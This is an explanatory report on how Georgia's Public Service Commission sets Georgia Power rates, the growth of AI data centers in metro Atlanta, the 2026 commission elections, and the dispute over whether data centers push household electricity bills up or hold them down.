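# Power bills, data centers and Georgia voters in the 2026 midterm elections

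## How Georgia sets power bills, and what was on the ballot in 2026

The five elected members of Georgia's Public Service Commission (PSC) decide what Georgia Power, the state's largest electric utility, may charge its customers. Georgia Power is a regulated monopoly owned by Southern Company. On November 3, 2026, Democrats won every statewide race in Georgia, including two PSC seats. Those seats gave them a majority on the commission for the first time in 30 years, according to *Democrats flip control of Georgia utility commission for first time in decades* (Jones, 2026). Much of the later reporting attributed the results to voters' anger at AI data centers and fear of higher electricity bills.

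### Why AI data centers use so much power

Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* defines a data center as a building that houses computer servers, storage and network equipment, along with the power and cooling gear to run them. Data centers have handled websites, card payments and stored files for decades, but AI has led to larger ones. According to the International Energy Agency's overview *Artificial intelligence*, a traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), while a large one built for AI can draw more than 100 MW, about as much as 100,000 households.

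The difference comes mostly from the chips. AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do huge numbers of calculations at once, and operators pack them tightly into racks, cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. According to *State of the Market*, by the real estate firm CBRE, a typical rack of ordinary servers used to need 3 to 10 kilowatts and only air cooling, while a rack of GPU servers now needs around 100 kilowatts and liquid cooling. The machines also run day and night.

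Data centers are using more electricity even though AI is becoming more efficient. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) estimates that the energy used per AI task falls at least tenfold each year. But more people use AI every year, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while data centers as a whole used 17% more.

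### How metro Atlanta came to lead in construction

Atlanta's advantage in attracting data centers began with railroads, according to *Atlanta was primed for the data center boom* (2025), part of a series in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The city started as the end of a rail line, and telecommunications companies later found it easy to run fiber-optic cable along the tracks and roads. The 1996 Olympics brought more fiber for foreign broadcasters. Networks now connect to one another in downtown buildings such as 56 Marietta, and a 450-mile fiber route links the city to undersea cables that land in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina.

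Demand for data center space jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center cluster, was short of electricity and land, so developers looked for other places with good fiber connections. Georgia had those, along with open land, available power and tax breaks. A Select Georgia brochure (2025) promoted industrial electricity prices below the national average and the state's 2018 sales tax exemption for qualifying data center equipment.

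Most of Georgia's data centers would probably exist without the exemption. The state auditor's *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (DOAA, 2025) summarizes a study by the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute that estimated the share at 70%.

Data center proposals rose abruptly after 2022. Georgia puts large projects through an infrastructure review, and the AJC counted six data center applications for that review across 11 metro Atlanta counties from 2020 through 2022. Developers filed another 44 between then and June 2025. CBRE ranked Atlanta the sixth-largest data center market in the United States in 2022 and the second-largest in the world by 2025, according to the AJC's *Data centers in Georgia*.

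In the first half of 2026, CBRE found 2,882 MW of data center capacity under construction in metro Atlanta, up 52% in a year. Northern Virginia had 2,420 MW, the first time CBRE had ranked it behind Atlanta. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) puts Atlanta's finished data centers at 1,803 MW, so developers there are building about 1.6 times what already exists. The AJC (2026) compared 3,450 MW to the output of three reactors at Plant Vogtle, the nuclear plant near Augusta. On that basis, the sites under construction would need the output of about two and a half reactors.

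Atlanta's lead depends on what is counted. CBRE tracks space that developers lease to other companies and typically leaves out data centers that owners build for themselves, according to *Georgia has no peers for data center construction* (Hansen, 2026). *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record*, from JLL, another real estate firm, gives a broader count that combines existing and unfinished capacity by state. Texas ranks first with 26,000 MW, and Virginia second with 13,000 MW.

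### Who sits on the PSC, and whose rates it sets

The PSC began in 1879 as a railroad regulator, and the legislature gave it authority over electric companies in 1907. Each of the five commissioners must live in a particular district, but the whole state votes on every seat. Commissioners serve staggered six-year terms.

The Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) sets rates only for Georgia Power, because it is the state's only investor-owned electric company. The commission's *The PSC* lists 42 cooperatives, called electric membership corporations, and 52 cities that also sell electricity. Their own boards or similar bodies set their prices. The PSC settles disputes over their territory and approves the cooperatives' financing, but otherwise has little role in their business. Together they cover most of Georgia's land, but Georgia Power serves the most people.

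Cooperative and city customers still vote for commissioners. So part of the electorate in a PSC race does not pay the rates the winner will set, and someone in that position who votes out of anger about a power bill is punishing the wrong officials. (Such a voter may of course have other reasons to care about data centers.)

For several years, Georgians could not vote out a commissioner because a lawsuit stopped the PSC elections due in 2022 and 2024. Residents of Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, had challenged the statewide elections on voting-rights grounds. Sitting members stayed on because Georgia law lets commissioners serve six years and then until voters have elected a successor, according to *How energy and electricity policy works in Georgia*, a guide from WABE, Atlanta's public radio station. Elections resumed in November 2025 on a new timetable set by the General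 Assembly, the state legislature.

| District | Commissioner before the 2025 election | Election originally due | New election date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jason Shaw | 2026 | 2028 |
| 2 | Tim Echols | 2022 | 2025 |
| 3 | Fitz Johnson | 2022 | 2025, for one year, then 2026 |
| 4 | Lauren "Bubba" McDonald | 2026 | 2028 |
| 5 | Tricia Pridemore | 2024 | 2026 |

All five commissioners were Republicans. By the time Georgians could vote again, in 2025, household rates had risen six times since the start of 2023, and Democrats won both seats on the ballot. The new timetable also put Districts 3 and 5 on the November 2026 ballot in place of the seats held by Shaw and McDonald, who keep them until after the 2028 election.

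### From a 20-year plan to a monthly bill

A new power plant reaches a household bill through a series of separate PSC decisions, often years apart.

The process starts with the integrated resource plan, in which Georgia Power forecasts every three years how much electricity its customers will need over the next 20 years and proposes how to supply it. The PSC holds hearings and approves a version of the plan. Much of the later argument about data centers is about this forecast, because it determines how many plants the company can justify.

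Even with an approved plan, Georgia Power must get a certificate from the PSC before it starts building a plant. Under Justia's *2018 Georgia Code* (2018), the commissioners must hold a public hearing, adopt a demand forecast and explain how the plant relates to the long-range plan. They can grant the certificate, which states an approved cost, or refuse it and authorize another way to meet the need.

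In their final order on Georgia Power's 2025 plan, the commissioners let the company seek certificates for up to 8,500 MW of new supply, according to *Resources for engaging at the Georgia Public Service Commission*, a guide from the Southern Environmental Law Center. The company applied separately for another 1,886 MW. The commissioners then approved about 9,900 MW, according to Georgia Power. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that almost all of the company's planned expansion is for data centers. CBRE's *Colocation Insights* describes the approval as making way for more than 10,000 MW of future data center growth.

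Paying for all this is the business of a rate case, which sets base rates. Base rates cover plants, lines, staff and the utility's allowed profit. The arithmetic behind them is standard for regulated utilities:

*revenue the company may collect = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (value of its investments × allowed rate of return)*

If a company spends $1 billion on a plant and regulators allow an 8% return, customers pay about $80 million for that return in the first year, plus the plant's operating costs and depreciation. The return shrinks as the plant depreciates, but customers pay it for decades.

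Once the commissioners have settled the total, they divide it among households, businesses and industry. They also decide how much to charge large-load customers, usually data centers, whose demand is big enough to need its own contract and new plants or lines. Cost shifting happens when other customers pay for equipment the utility built mainly for large loads. A household's bill can rise because the total grew or because the household's share grew. It can also fall if a new customer pays more than it adds to costs.

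The Georgia Public Service Commission's *How Does the Commission Decide a Rate Case?* describes how rates are set. Georgia Power files its request, and the commissioners normally suspend the new rates for five months while staff examine the company's figures. The Public Interest Advocacy Staff, which works separately from the commissioners, acts as a kind of prosecutor and usually opposes the increase. Outside groups can join the case, demand information and question witnesses. The commissioners must decide within six months of the filing. If they miss the deadline, the company may collect everything it asked for, but it must post a bond and may have to refund the money later.

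The commissioners cannot set rates as low as they like. The U.S. Supreme Court has ruled that a utility must be able to earn a return comparable to that of businesses with similar risks, and Georgia Power can appeal the commissioners' decisions in court.

Georgia law also does not say how often rate cases must happen. *Georgia Electric Utility Rate Case Overview* (2022), by the Atlanta nonprofit Southface, describes the three-year cycle as a practice that developed around the long-range plan. In 2025 the commissioners departed from that cycle by extending the rate plan they had approved in 2022 and freezing base rates through at least the end of 2028, according to Georgia Power's announcement. The company is due to file its next base-rate case in 2028.

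The commission considers fuel and storm repair costs in separate cases. The freeze on base rates did not cover these costs, so a customer's total bill can still change. Georgia Power recovers what it spends on natural gas and other fuel, and says it earns no profit on that part of the bill. On May 28, 2026, the commissioners voted unanimously for a settlement covering fuel and storm damage, mostly from Hurricane Helene, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Bigger Savings for Ratepayers* (2026).

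Georgia Power and the advocacy staff negotiated that settlement, as well as the agreements behind the base-rate freeze and the 9,900 MW of new supply. The commissioners then voted on each deal. They have the final say, but much of the bargaining happens before a case reaches them.

Georgia Power customers who voted in November 2026 were paying base rates that dated from the 2022 plan. The cost of the newly approved supply cannot enter base rates until the freeze ends, so voters worried about paying for it were worried mostly about future bills.

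### What was on the ballot, and what was not

The November 2026 ballot included races for governor, the U.S. Senate and House, the other statewide executive offices, every seat in the legislature and the two PSC seats. In the PSC's District 3, Democrat Peter Hubbard faced Fitz Johnson, the Republican he had beaten in 2025 to win a one-year term.

District 5 was an open seat because Pridemore announced in February that she would not seek another term (AJC, 2026). She resigned in September, and Governor Brian Kemp, a Republican, appointed former commissioner Stan Wise, who was not a candidate, to serve until December 31 (AJC, 2026). Shelia Edwards, a Democrat, ran against Josh Tolbert, a Republican.

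Georgia had no data center question on the ballot, either statewide or locally, as Hansen (2026) wrote in *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?*. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counted 41 local measures in other states on election day, and voters favored limiting data centers in 40 of them. They approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. The measures were in ten states, and 21 of them were in Ohio, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

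The 40-out-of-41 result is weak evidence about Georgia. Local measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, so these communities are not a representative sample of the country. In Georgia, local governments imposed the restrictions. Coweta County temporarily halted new data center projects, and Atlanta barred data centers from some neighborhoods.

Georgia voters' views on these issues therefore have to be inferred from races between candidates, which is much harder. Someone who voted for Hubbard may have wanted lower power bills or fewer data centers, but may just as well have been voting for every Democrat on the ballot or against the party in the White House, and the vote totals don't distinguish between these motives.

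People interpret the result differently partly because they disagree about the facts. Utilities and their critics dispute whether data centers raise household bills. The IEA says new demand can raise prices where supply is tight and lower them where plants have spare capacity. People also disagree about whether bills explain the hostility to data centers, since opponents complain about water, noise, land and tax breaks as well. Brionté McCorkle, who runs the advocacy group Georgia Conservation Voters, told Hansen that the dislike of data centers is a proxy for a wider worry about affordability. If she is right, polls on data centers may be measuring that worry instead.

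Democrats did well across the country that year, so it is unclear whether any of this changed votes. It is also unclear what the winners can do, since base rates are frozen through 2028 and the PSC has already approved the 9,900 MW.

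## The view that data centers push household bills up

People who hold this view think Georgia Power is expanding mainly for data centers and will leave other customers to pay much of the cost. Two of them, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, sit on the PSC. Johnson, a Democrat who won her seat in 2025, wants data centers to pay their own costs, according to TIME's *Alicia Johnson* (2026). In February 2026 the three Republican commissioners outvoted Johnson and Hubbard on a request to reconsider the 9,900 MW expansion. Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Georgia PSC Majority Doubles Down on Saddling Customers* (2026) condemned the vote.

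The most detailed arguments come from outside the Public Service Commission (PSC). Patty Durand founded the nonprofit Georgians for Affordable Energy and once ran for the PSC. Brionté McCorkle of Georgia Conservation Voters has joined her in formal complaints. Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center represent two nonprofits, Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface, in PSC cases.

### Bills already paid and bills still to come

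Critics often discuss past rate increases and future ones together. In *Data center expansion in Georgia has implications for consumers’ power bills*, Durand (2026) lists six rate increases totaling 40% in three years, then explains how data centers shift costs to households. Durand says the largest increase, in May 2024, paid for two new reactors at Plant Vogtle, but a reader could easily conclude that data centers caused all six.

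Data centers are also an unlikely cause of today's base rates. Georgia Power expected no significant data center growth when it filed its long-range plan in January 2022, according to *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* (Newsome, Hayet and Wellborn, 2025), a filing for the PSC's advocacy staff. The commissioners approved the plan behind today's base rates later that year. A spike in gas and coal costs also added $16 a month to the average household bill in 2023, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025).

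Evidence from other states can be misleading about Georgia. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) cites an analysis by the independent monitor of the mid-Atlantic power grid, which attributed $9.3 billion of one year's price increases to data centers. Utilities on that grid rely on a regional market, where a forecast of higher demand can raise prices long before anyone builds a plant. Georgia Power's customers instead pay rates that the PSC sets.

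Critics in Georgia take their evidence about what customers have already paid from the fuel accounts. Most of their other arguments concern base rates that will take effect in 2029 or later.

### New plants and lines that everyone shares

Suppose Georgia Power builds a gas plant because it expects several new data centers. The plant feeds the same network as every other plant, so nobody can trace its power to particular customers. If the commissioners divide the cost roughly by how much power each group of customers uses, households help pay for a plant that the company would not have built without the data centers. The same applies to high-voltage lines.

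Durand's evidence that this will happen comes from a Georgia Senate hearing in February 2026. The committee's chair asked a Georgia Power executive whether data centers were making large down payments on the gas plants planned to serve them. The executive said they were not, since "the bulk system can be enjoyed by all customers." Durand concludes that the company plans to spread the cost of five gas plants across everyone's rates. That doesn't quite follow, since a data center can instead pay for a plant through its bills over many years. But the company clearly regards the plants as shared equipment, which is what critics object to.

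Newsome and colleagues estimated that the projects Georgia Power would own require about $20 billion of investment, and that customers would pay $50 billion to $60 billion for them over their operating lives. Those customers include the data centers. The staff assumed that gas plants last 45 years and batteries 20. The lifetime cost often appears without that time span. For instance, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia regulators won't revisit approval of new power plants for data centers* (2026) described an expansion that would take place over five years and cost as much as $60 billion.

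Staff put the cost of all the new supply at about $20 a month for a typical household by 2031. Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *Lame Duck Commission Sides with Georgia Power and Data Centers* compares that with the $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" that Georgia Power promised from data center revenue, and concludes that bills will go up. The comparison is unreliable because Georgia Power calculated the $8.50 after deducting costs it had assigned to data centers, and the $20 may include some of the same costs. The company has not disclosed how it divided the costs, so outsiders cannot reliably calculate the net effect on bills.

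In February 2026, Durand writes, the U.S. Department of Energy announced more than $26 billion in loans to Southern Company for grid expansion, including about $22 billion for Georgia Power. She also objects that nothing commits data centers, rather than households, to cover the debt. The closest thing to such a commitment is a PSC order from April 2025, before the loans, that told Georgia Power to protect existing customers from "any of the costs" of adding large ones.

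The loan, however, doesn't add to the cost of the plants. A utility normally borrows part of what it spends on construction and repays lenders from customers' bills, so a cheaper loan reduces the total they repay. The department presented the loan as a way to save customers money. Whether households repay part of it depends on how the commissioners divide the cost of the plants, the same question Durand raised about down payments.

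### Plants that data centers may not use

Households could also pay more if data centers go elsewhere or use less power than they planned. The construction costs of any power plants Georgia Power built for them would stay the same, and the remaining customers would have to cover those costs.

The PSC's own staff made this argument in November 2025. Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025) warned in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* that most of the proposed generation was speculative and that customers could pay for plants nobody needed. Newsome and colleagues recommended approving 3,125 MW, enough to serve data centers that had signed contracts, and another 4,298 MW only if more data centers signed. They recommended rejecting the rest.

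State law makes the decision hard to undo. Once the PSC has certified a plant, it can exclude construction costs within the approved amount only for fraud, concealment, failure to disclose a material fact, imprudence or criminal misconduct, according to Sherrier (2025), in *Post-Hearing Brief of Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface Energy Institute*. These grounds don't include weak demand, but they do mean that Durand and her allies overstated the rule when they told the PSC that customers must reimburse Georgia Power for all its capital spending plus profit.

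Sherrier, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center, also writes that a data center that leaves early must keep making minimum payments for only two years. On a 15-year contract, he says, more than a decade of bills could go unpaid, while the gas plant would still have decades to run.

The staff dropped their objection in December 2025, after Georgia Power agreed to what the Georgia Public Service Commission called a financial backstop for the expected demand. According to Sherrier, staff still regarded about half of the projected need as speculative. Environmental groups sued in March 2026, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Environmental groups sue over Georgia Power’s energy expansion for data centers*. They argued that the approved supply exceeded Georgia Power's needs by 757 MW, even on the company's own figures. A gas unit planned for Plant McIntosh, one of the projects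 staff had wanted to reject, has exactly that capacity.

Household bills could rise in the future if customers have to pay for power plants built for data centers that never open or don't stay. This has not happened yet, and it will not if enough data centers open and stay.

### More expensive fuel

Critics' best evidence concerns fuel costs. Households pay for fuel at a rate the PSC sets based on Georgia Power's costs. New large data centers and many other big customers instead pay a real-time price that changes hourly. Georgia Power credits part of that payment to its fuel account. If the credit is too small, customers on the ordinary fuel rate pay the difference.

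In the 2026 fuel case, the Georgia Public Service Commission's staff compared these credits with Georgia Power's average fuel cost. The credit was lower in every month from January 2023 through December 2025, by about $9 per megawatt-hour on average. Staff estimated that the gap could total nearly $200 million a year, assuming 20 million megawatt-hours of real-time sales and a gap of $10 per megawatt-hour.

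Staff were examining how Georgia Power divides the money between its fuel and base-rate accounts, not how much large customers pay in total. Other large customers also pay real-time prices, so the $200 million doesn't show that data centers underpaid by that amount. Still, money that goes to the base-rate account doesn't reduce the fuel charge, and with base rates frozen, it doesn't automatically lower household bills either. Staff asked the commissioners to open a separate investigation.

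A more specific example is the cost of reserving space on gas pipelines, which Georgia Power recovers through the fuel charge. Staff estimated that real-time customers' share of this cost for 2023 through 2025 was about $57.6 million, and found that none of their payments went to the fuel account to cover it. At a hearing in May, a company witness agreed that other customers pay all of the pipeline costs in the fuel charge, according to the *Post-Hearing Brief of Georgia Interfaith Power & Light and Southface Institute* (Whitfield, 2026).

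The witness limited his answer to "that specific docket." Georgia Power says another part of the real-time price helps cover fixed costs, including pipelines, but staff could not tell how that worked. Whitfield's brief includes a table of eight fuel-related costs to which new data centers contribute $0, but the zeros count only contributions to the fuel account. The table also includes costs that data centers did not cause, such as a $43.9 million discount for senior citizens.

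Whitfield argues that households have also paid for bad forecasts. She writes that when large customers paid less than Georgia Power had expected, the company added the shortfall to what smaller customers owed for fuel. The company's testimony partly supports this. Georgia Power attributed the shortfall mainly to higher coal use and to gas prices that were lower than it had assumed when forecasting real-time revenue. The way the company divides the cost of forecasting errors would be a problem even without data centers, but the problem gets bigger as real-time sales grow. Whitfield expects those sales to rise from about a quarter of Georgia Power's energy use to about half within three years.

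Durand's claim that households began paying for data center gas plants on June 1, 2026 goes beyond the filings. Whitfield says the new pipeline costs begin in November 2027, and the units Durand names, at Plants Bowen and Wansley, will not open until after May 2028. The fuel rate that started in June is based on two years of projected costs, so households may already be paying some of the pipeline costs. These costs total about $118 million through May 2028. Georgia Power hopes to resell $73 million of the pipeline space until the new plants need it, and most of the rest is for gas units at Plant Yates that the PSC approved to serve data centers.

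Household bills fell by about $4 a month in June, according to Inside Climate News' *Georgia Power Rates Dip, But the Savings Aren’t Likely to Last*. Customers had finished paying off an earlier spike in gas prices, which had cost them more than $10 a month. But Whitfield notes that the charge for current fuel rose by more than $4 at the same time.

The main concern about future bills is that data centers make fuel more expensive for everyone. They run day and night, so Georgia Power has to use less efficient plants more often and buy more power from others. Staff modeled the power system with and without the new data centers and found that they would raise average fuel costs by roughly 5% to 11% in each month of 2028. Fuel has made up about 27% of the average residential bill, so that increase would add roughly 1% to 3% to the bill. According to Whitfield, Georgia Power offered no competing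 analysis.

Projections are mixed on the critics' usual claim that data centers mean burning more gas. Staff's figures show the share of Georgia Power's energy from its own gas plants falling from 26.5% in 2025 to 23.8% in the year to May 2029. Purchased power, much of it also from gas plants, rises from 24.2% to 31.7%, and coal's share rises slightly. A change of $1 per million British thermal units in the price of gas can now move the company's costs by $260 million, according to Houston, Berrigan and colleagues (2026), who testified for Georgia Power in *Hearing Transcript Vol. II*. In 2010, it would have taken a change of more than $2 to move costs by that much.

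Georgia Power denies any subsidy. "Large users are paying their fair share," a spokesperson told Inside Climate News. The May 2026 settlement did not resolve the question, and the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) credited staff with insisting on a separate case to study it.

### Industrial rates and private contracts

Durand also argues that data centers come to Georgia because residential rates have risen while industrial rates stay below the national average. The average Georgia Power household bill rose by more than $43 a month from 2022 to 2025, according to Capital & Main's *In Georgia, the Power Bill Comes Due* (2026). The state's recruiters advertise low industrial power prices.

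This is weak evidence that households subsidize data centers. Factories generally pay less per kilowatt-hour than households because they take power at high voltage and use it steadily, which makes them cheaper to serve. Staff's testimony also describes data centers as commercial customers, so the average industrial price may be a poor guide to what they pay. Comparing a data center's payments with the cost of serving it would be much more informative.

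Outsiders can't make that comparison. Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center asked in November 2025 to see one of the new large-load contracts. Georgia Power's lawyer replied that the contracts were "individually negotiated and highly confidential" and that the company would show them only to the PSC and its staff. According to Sherrier, the company refused even though his side had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The public filings don't show whether any data centers have won discounts.

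### The profit in building

Critics also distrust Georgia Power's forecasts because the company earns a return on what it builds. If a forecast is too high but the PSC lets the company recover the spending, shareholders lose little and can earn more.

Durand, McCorkle and two other advocates made this case in June 2025, when they asked three commissioners to withdraw from the decision on the base-rate freeze. Their complaint, *Complaint and Recusal from Georgia Power Company's Proposed Base Rate Freeze* (Durand, Kyler and colleagues, 2025), put the company's return on equity, the profit on shareholders' money, at 11.9%, against an industry norm of 9.57%. The PSC's 2022 rate plan set the return at 10.5%, and 11.9% is the most the company can earn before it has to share the excess with customers. The advocates also objected that the freeze canceled the 2025 rate case but not the spending, so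 the expansion's costs would not be examined publicly for another three years.

The projects Georgia Power chose are consistent with this argument. The company would own 7,065 MW of the 9,886 MW it proposed, or about 71%. Staff recommended 3,125 MW, about two-thirds of which Georgia Power would buy from existing plants. Staff preferred those purchases partly because they carried no risk of construction delays or cost overruns. But ownership alone doesn't prove that the company chose its projects for profit, and staff acknowledged that it had picked its new gas plants through competitive bidding.

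### The missing consumer advocate

Georgia used to have a Consumers' Utility Counsel, who argued against decisions like these on behalf of residential and small-business customers, according to The Moultrie Observer's *Former PSC candidate launches utility consumer watchdog ahead of Georgia Power hearings* (2025). The state abolished the office about 18 years ago. Durand says Georgia is one of only five states without one, and Capitol Beat reported her complaint that the legislature had failed two years in a row to bring it back.

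The PSC's advocacy staff represent households, but not households alone. They produced much of the evidence that critics now cite, and in 2026 they negotiated Georgia Power's storm charge down from $269 million a year to $109 million. But they can also settle. In the expansion case, in less than a month, they went from recommending about a third of the company's request to supporting all of it.

Environmental groups can join PSC cases, but with fewer resources and less information. They cannot take part directly in settlement talks and often lack the discovery rights needed to obtain company records, according to Inside Climate News's *Georgia Hasn’t Had a Consumer Advocate for Electric Ratepayers for 18 Years*. Durand says that public-interest lawyers at the PSC have no discovery rights at all, which she calls unique to Georgia, but the commission's guide says outside parties can demand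 information. In practice, the two Southern Environmental Law Center briefs rely heavily on answers that Georgia Power gave the commission's staff.

A consumer counsel with access to the contracts could have checked whether data centers cover their costs, and might have pressed for a better settlement. It is less clear what this would have changed, because the commissioners approved the expansion unanimously after hearing the case against it from their own staff and several outside groups.

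## The view that data centers hold household bills down

Georgia Power and its allies think data centers pay more than it costs to serve them, and that the surplus covers costs other customers would otherwise pay. The slogan in Georgia Power's *Customer Protection Pledge* is "They pay more, so you pay less." Chris Womack, chief executive of Southern Company, makes the same argument to investors, and Jason Shaw, the Republican who chairs the PSC, makes it to the public. Tim Echols, a Republican who lost his PSC seat in 2025, called data centers the most controversial issue of his campaign and wrote in *Data centers in Georgia should lead the way on clean energy sources* (2026) that the controversy had led the commission to make sure customers got lower bills.

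### How a new customer can lower other people's bills

A utility has to pay for its plants, lines and debt however much power it sells, and its customers share that cost. A new customer that pays more than it adds to the utility's costs leaves less for the others to cover.

Suppose a utility must collect $1 billion a year for equipment it already owns, and serving a new data center would cost another $100 million a year. If the data center pays $130 million, the other customers owe $970 million instead of $1 billion. If it pays only $90 million, they owe $1.01 billion.

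*saving for other customers = what the new customer pays − what serving it adds to the utility's costs*

Womack told investors in October 2025 that Southern designs its large contracts to cover this added cost and also benefit existing customers, according to MarketBeat (2025). The payments are easy to measure, but the added cost is an estimate because it depends on which plants the utility would have built anyway. The argument is strongest where existing plants have spare capacity, since serving a new customer then adds little cost besides fuel. Georgia Power is building thousands of megawatts of new supply, so the data centers it serves have to pay much more before other customers benefit.

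The most useful evidence from other states comes from the consulting firm E3's review of 11 studies, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026). It found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, funded the review and read it before publication. An earlier E3 study for Virginia's legislature reached the same conclusion about the world's largest data center market. Another E3 study, of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, found that each site paid an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

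The review also cites a comparison in which demand grew most and rates rose least in Texas and Virginia, while demand fell and rates rose most in California and New York. This is weak evidence that data centers lower bills, since states differ in many other ways, including wildfire prevention spending. A Georgia Tech working paper found that rates rose slightly on average after a county got its first data center. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research is retrospective and that nobody knows how well the newer contract protections will work over time. Georgia Power's case depends heavily on those protections.

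Others credit Georgia's system of regulation. Doyle (2026), in *Georgia maximizes data center growth while protecting energy consumers*, argues that the PSC can control costs because it oversees both the power plants and the grid, whereas states that rely on wholesale markets have had volatile prices. Doyle runs the Consumer Energy Alliance, whose members include Georgia Power. But customers bear much of the long-term risk of investments under Georgia's kind of system, as the E3 review points out.

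The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a national advocacy group, makes the weaker argument that the expansion of Georgia Power's plants, rather than the end of an earlier fuel charge, lowered bills in June 2026. The group also estimates that data centers used 6.4% of Georgia's electricity in 2025, but most of the dispute is about plants for data centers that have not opened yet.

### The 2025 rule on very large customers

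In 2023, before it had any special rules for data centers, Georgia Power testified that its existing rates gave it the tools to deliver the "downward pressure" it was promising, according to Sherrier (2025), in *Motion for Commission Oversight of New Large Load Customer Contracts*. By December 2024 the company wanted more tools. Georgia Power (2024) told the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC) that its committed and potential projects totaled 19,900 MW, and that some customers might never arrive or might leave before they had paid for the equipment built for them. For comparison, the company had about 22,000 MW of generation statewide, according to the PSC's *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025).

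The commissioners, all Republicans at the time, unanimously approved the new rule in January 2025. It applies to new customers who expect to use at least 100 MW at one site. Georgia Power "may require" these customers to accept longer contracts, minimum bills, collateral and exit payments, but the rule does not set any of these terms. The Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Approving Revisions to Georgia Power Company's Rules and Regulations* (2025) also requires the company to use this discretion to protect existing customers.

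Georgia Power can charge a data center up front for equipment near the site, such as a substation, but it recovers the cost of power plants and the wider grid through later bills. When a company says a data center will "pay for its infrastructure," it can mean either kind of payment, and only an upfront payment removes the risk that the data center leaves before paying.

The most important protection is the minimum bill. Each billing period, a large customer pays the normal rate for the power it used or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. A data center that reserves 500 MW and uses hardly any still owes the minimum. Georgia Power sets the minimum to recover the cost of new plants and high-voltage lines, but by April 2025 it had given the PSC's staff only a framework, not a calculation they could repeat. Staff found the framework reasonable in concept but said they could not judge the amounts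 until they saw actual contracts, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025).

The commissioners can later raise the normal rates, which data centers must pay, but they can't raise the minimum bill in a signed contract. If a gas plant costs more than expected, data centers that use a lot of power can help cover the difference, but one that leaves or uses little power owes only the original minimum.

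Georgia Power says contracts run for 15 to 25 years. Even a 25-year contract could end with 20 years left in a gas plant's assumed 45-year life. Other customers would lose money if the plant's remaining cost were high and nobody else wanted the power. That may not happen, because a utility recovers more of a plant's cost in its early years and could find a new buyer.

Under the draft terms that the commission described in April 2025, a data center that leaves early must keep paying the minimum bill for the rest of its contract. Those terms are difficult to reconcile with the two-year limit in Sherrier's brief without seeing the contracts. The pledge mentions only a "substantial termination payment," which could fit either the draft terms or the brief.

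Collateral helps cover the exit payment if a customer can't pay it. Georgia Power requires collateral but does not publish the amount or form. Virginia regulators approved $1.5 million per megawatt for one utility, with discounts of up to 70% for customers with good credit, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC, 2026). At that rate, a 3,200 MW data center would post $4.8 billion, or about $1.4 billion with the full discount.

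Georgia Power must send each contract to the PSC's staff at least 30 days before signing it. If staff don't object within 30 days, the contract takes effect without a vote. If they do object, it still takes effect unless the commissioners act within another 30 days. This gives staff some bargaining power, but it also lets elected commissioners stay out of very large decisions.

Shaw thinks customers would be safe even if demand fell short. Shaw (2026), in *PSC Chairman Jason Shaw*, wrote that the PSC could suspend projects that had not started, close older plants early, end purchase agreements or have Georgia Power sell spare electricity, and that the state would have five years to adjust. These options could reduce the losses, but suspensions would not apply to plants already under construction, and income from spare electricity would depend on its price at the time. Shaw also predicted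 in February 2026 that Georgia Power would sign enough contracts within ten months to use all the newly approved supply. In late August, the company and PSC staff still described some of those contracts as future ones.

### The OpenAI contract

The biggest test of the rule so far is OpenAI's plan, announced on July 22, 2026, for a $20 billion data center in Effingham County, near Savannah. The site needs about 3,200 MW, as much as three of Plant Vogtle's reactors produce, and would be the largest electricity user in Georgia. Georgia Power will supply it in phases from 2028 to 2032, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026).

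Georgia Power says the agreement lasts 25 years and requires OpenAI to cut its use by up to 1,000 MW when the utility needs the power elsewhere. This could matter a lot for household bills because a utility needs enough plants to meet demand in its busiest hours. A customer who uses less in those hours can buy power all year without requiring as many new plants. The benefit depends on how often and how quickly Georgia Power can require these cuts, which the company has not announced.

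Georgia Power had filed the contract for review on July 15, the same day it announced its customer pledge (Georgia Power, 2026). All 100 or so pages of the public version were blacked out. Mark Woodall of the Sierra Club told the commissioners he had read it in about five seconds. Jeff Beauvais, of the coastal group One Hundred Miles, objected that the company had concealed even already public facts, such as the location and peak demand (The Current GA, 2026).

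NRDC, the Sierra Club's Georgia chapter and the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy asked staff to object. The groups wanted a contract of at least 20 years and a minimum bill based on at least 80% of the power OpenAI had reserved. They wanted the main terms made public and a commission vote on very large contracts, such as those above 500 MW. In their letter, they warned that households could be assigned roughly half the cost of new generation under Georgia Power's usual method, which divides plant costs by each customer class's share of demand at the busiest hour of each month.

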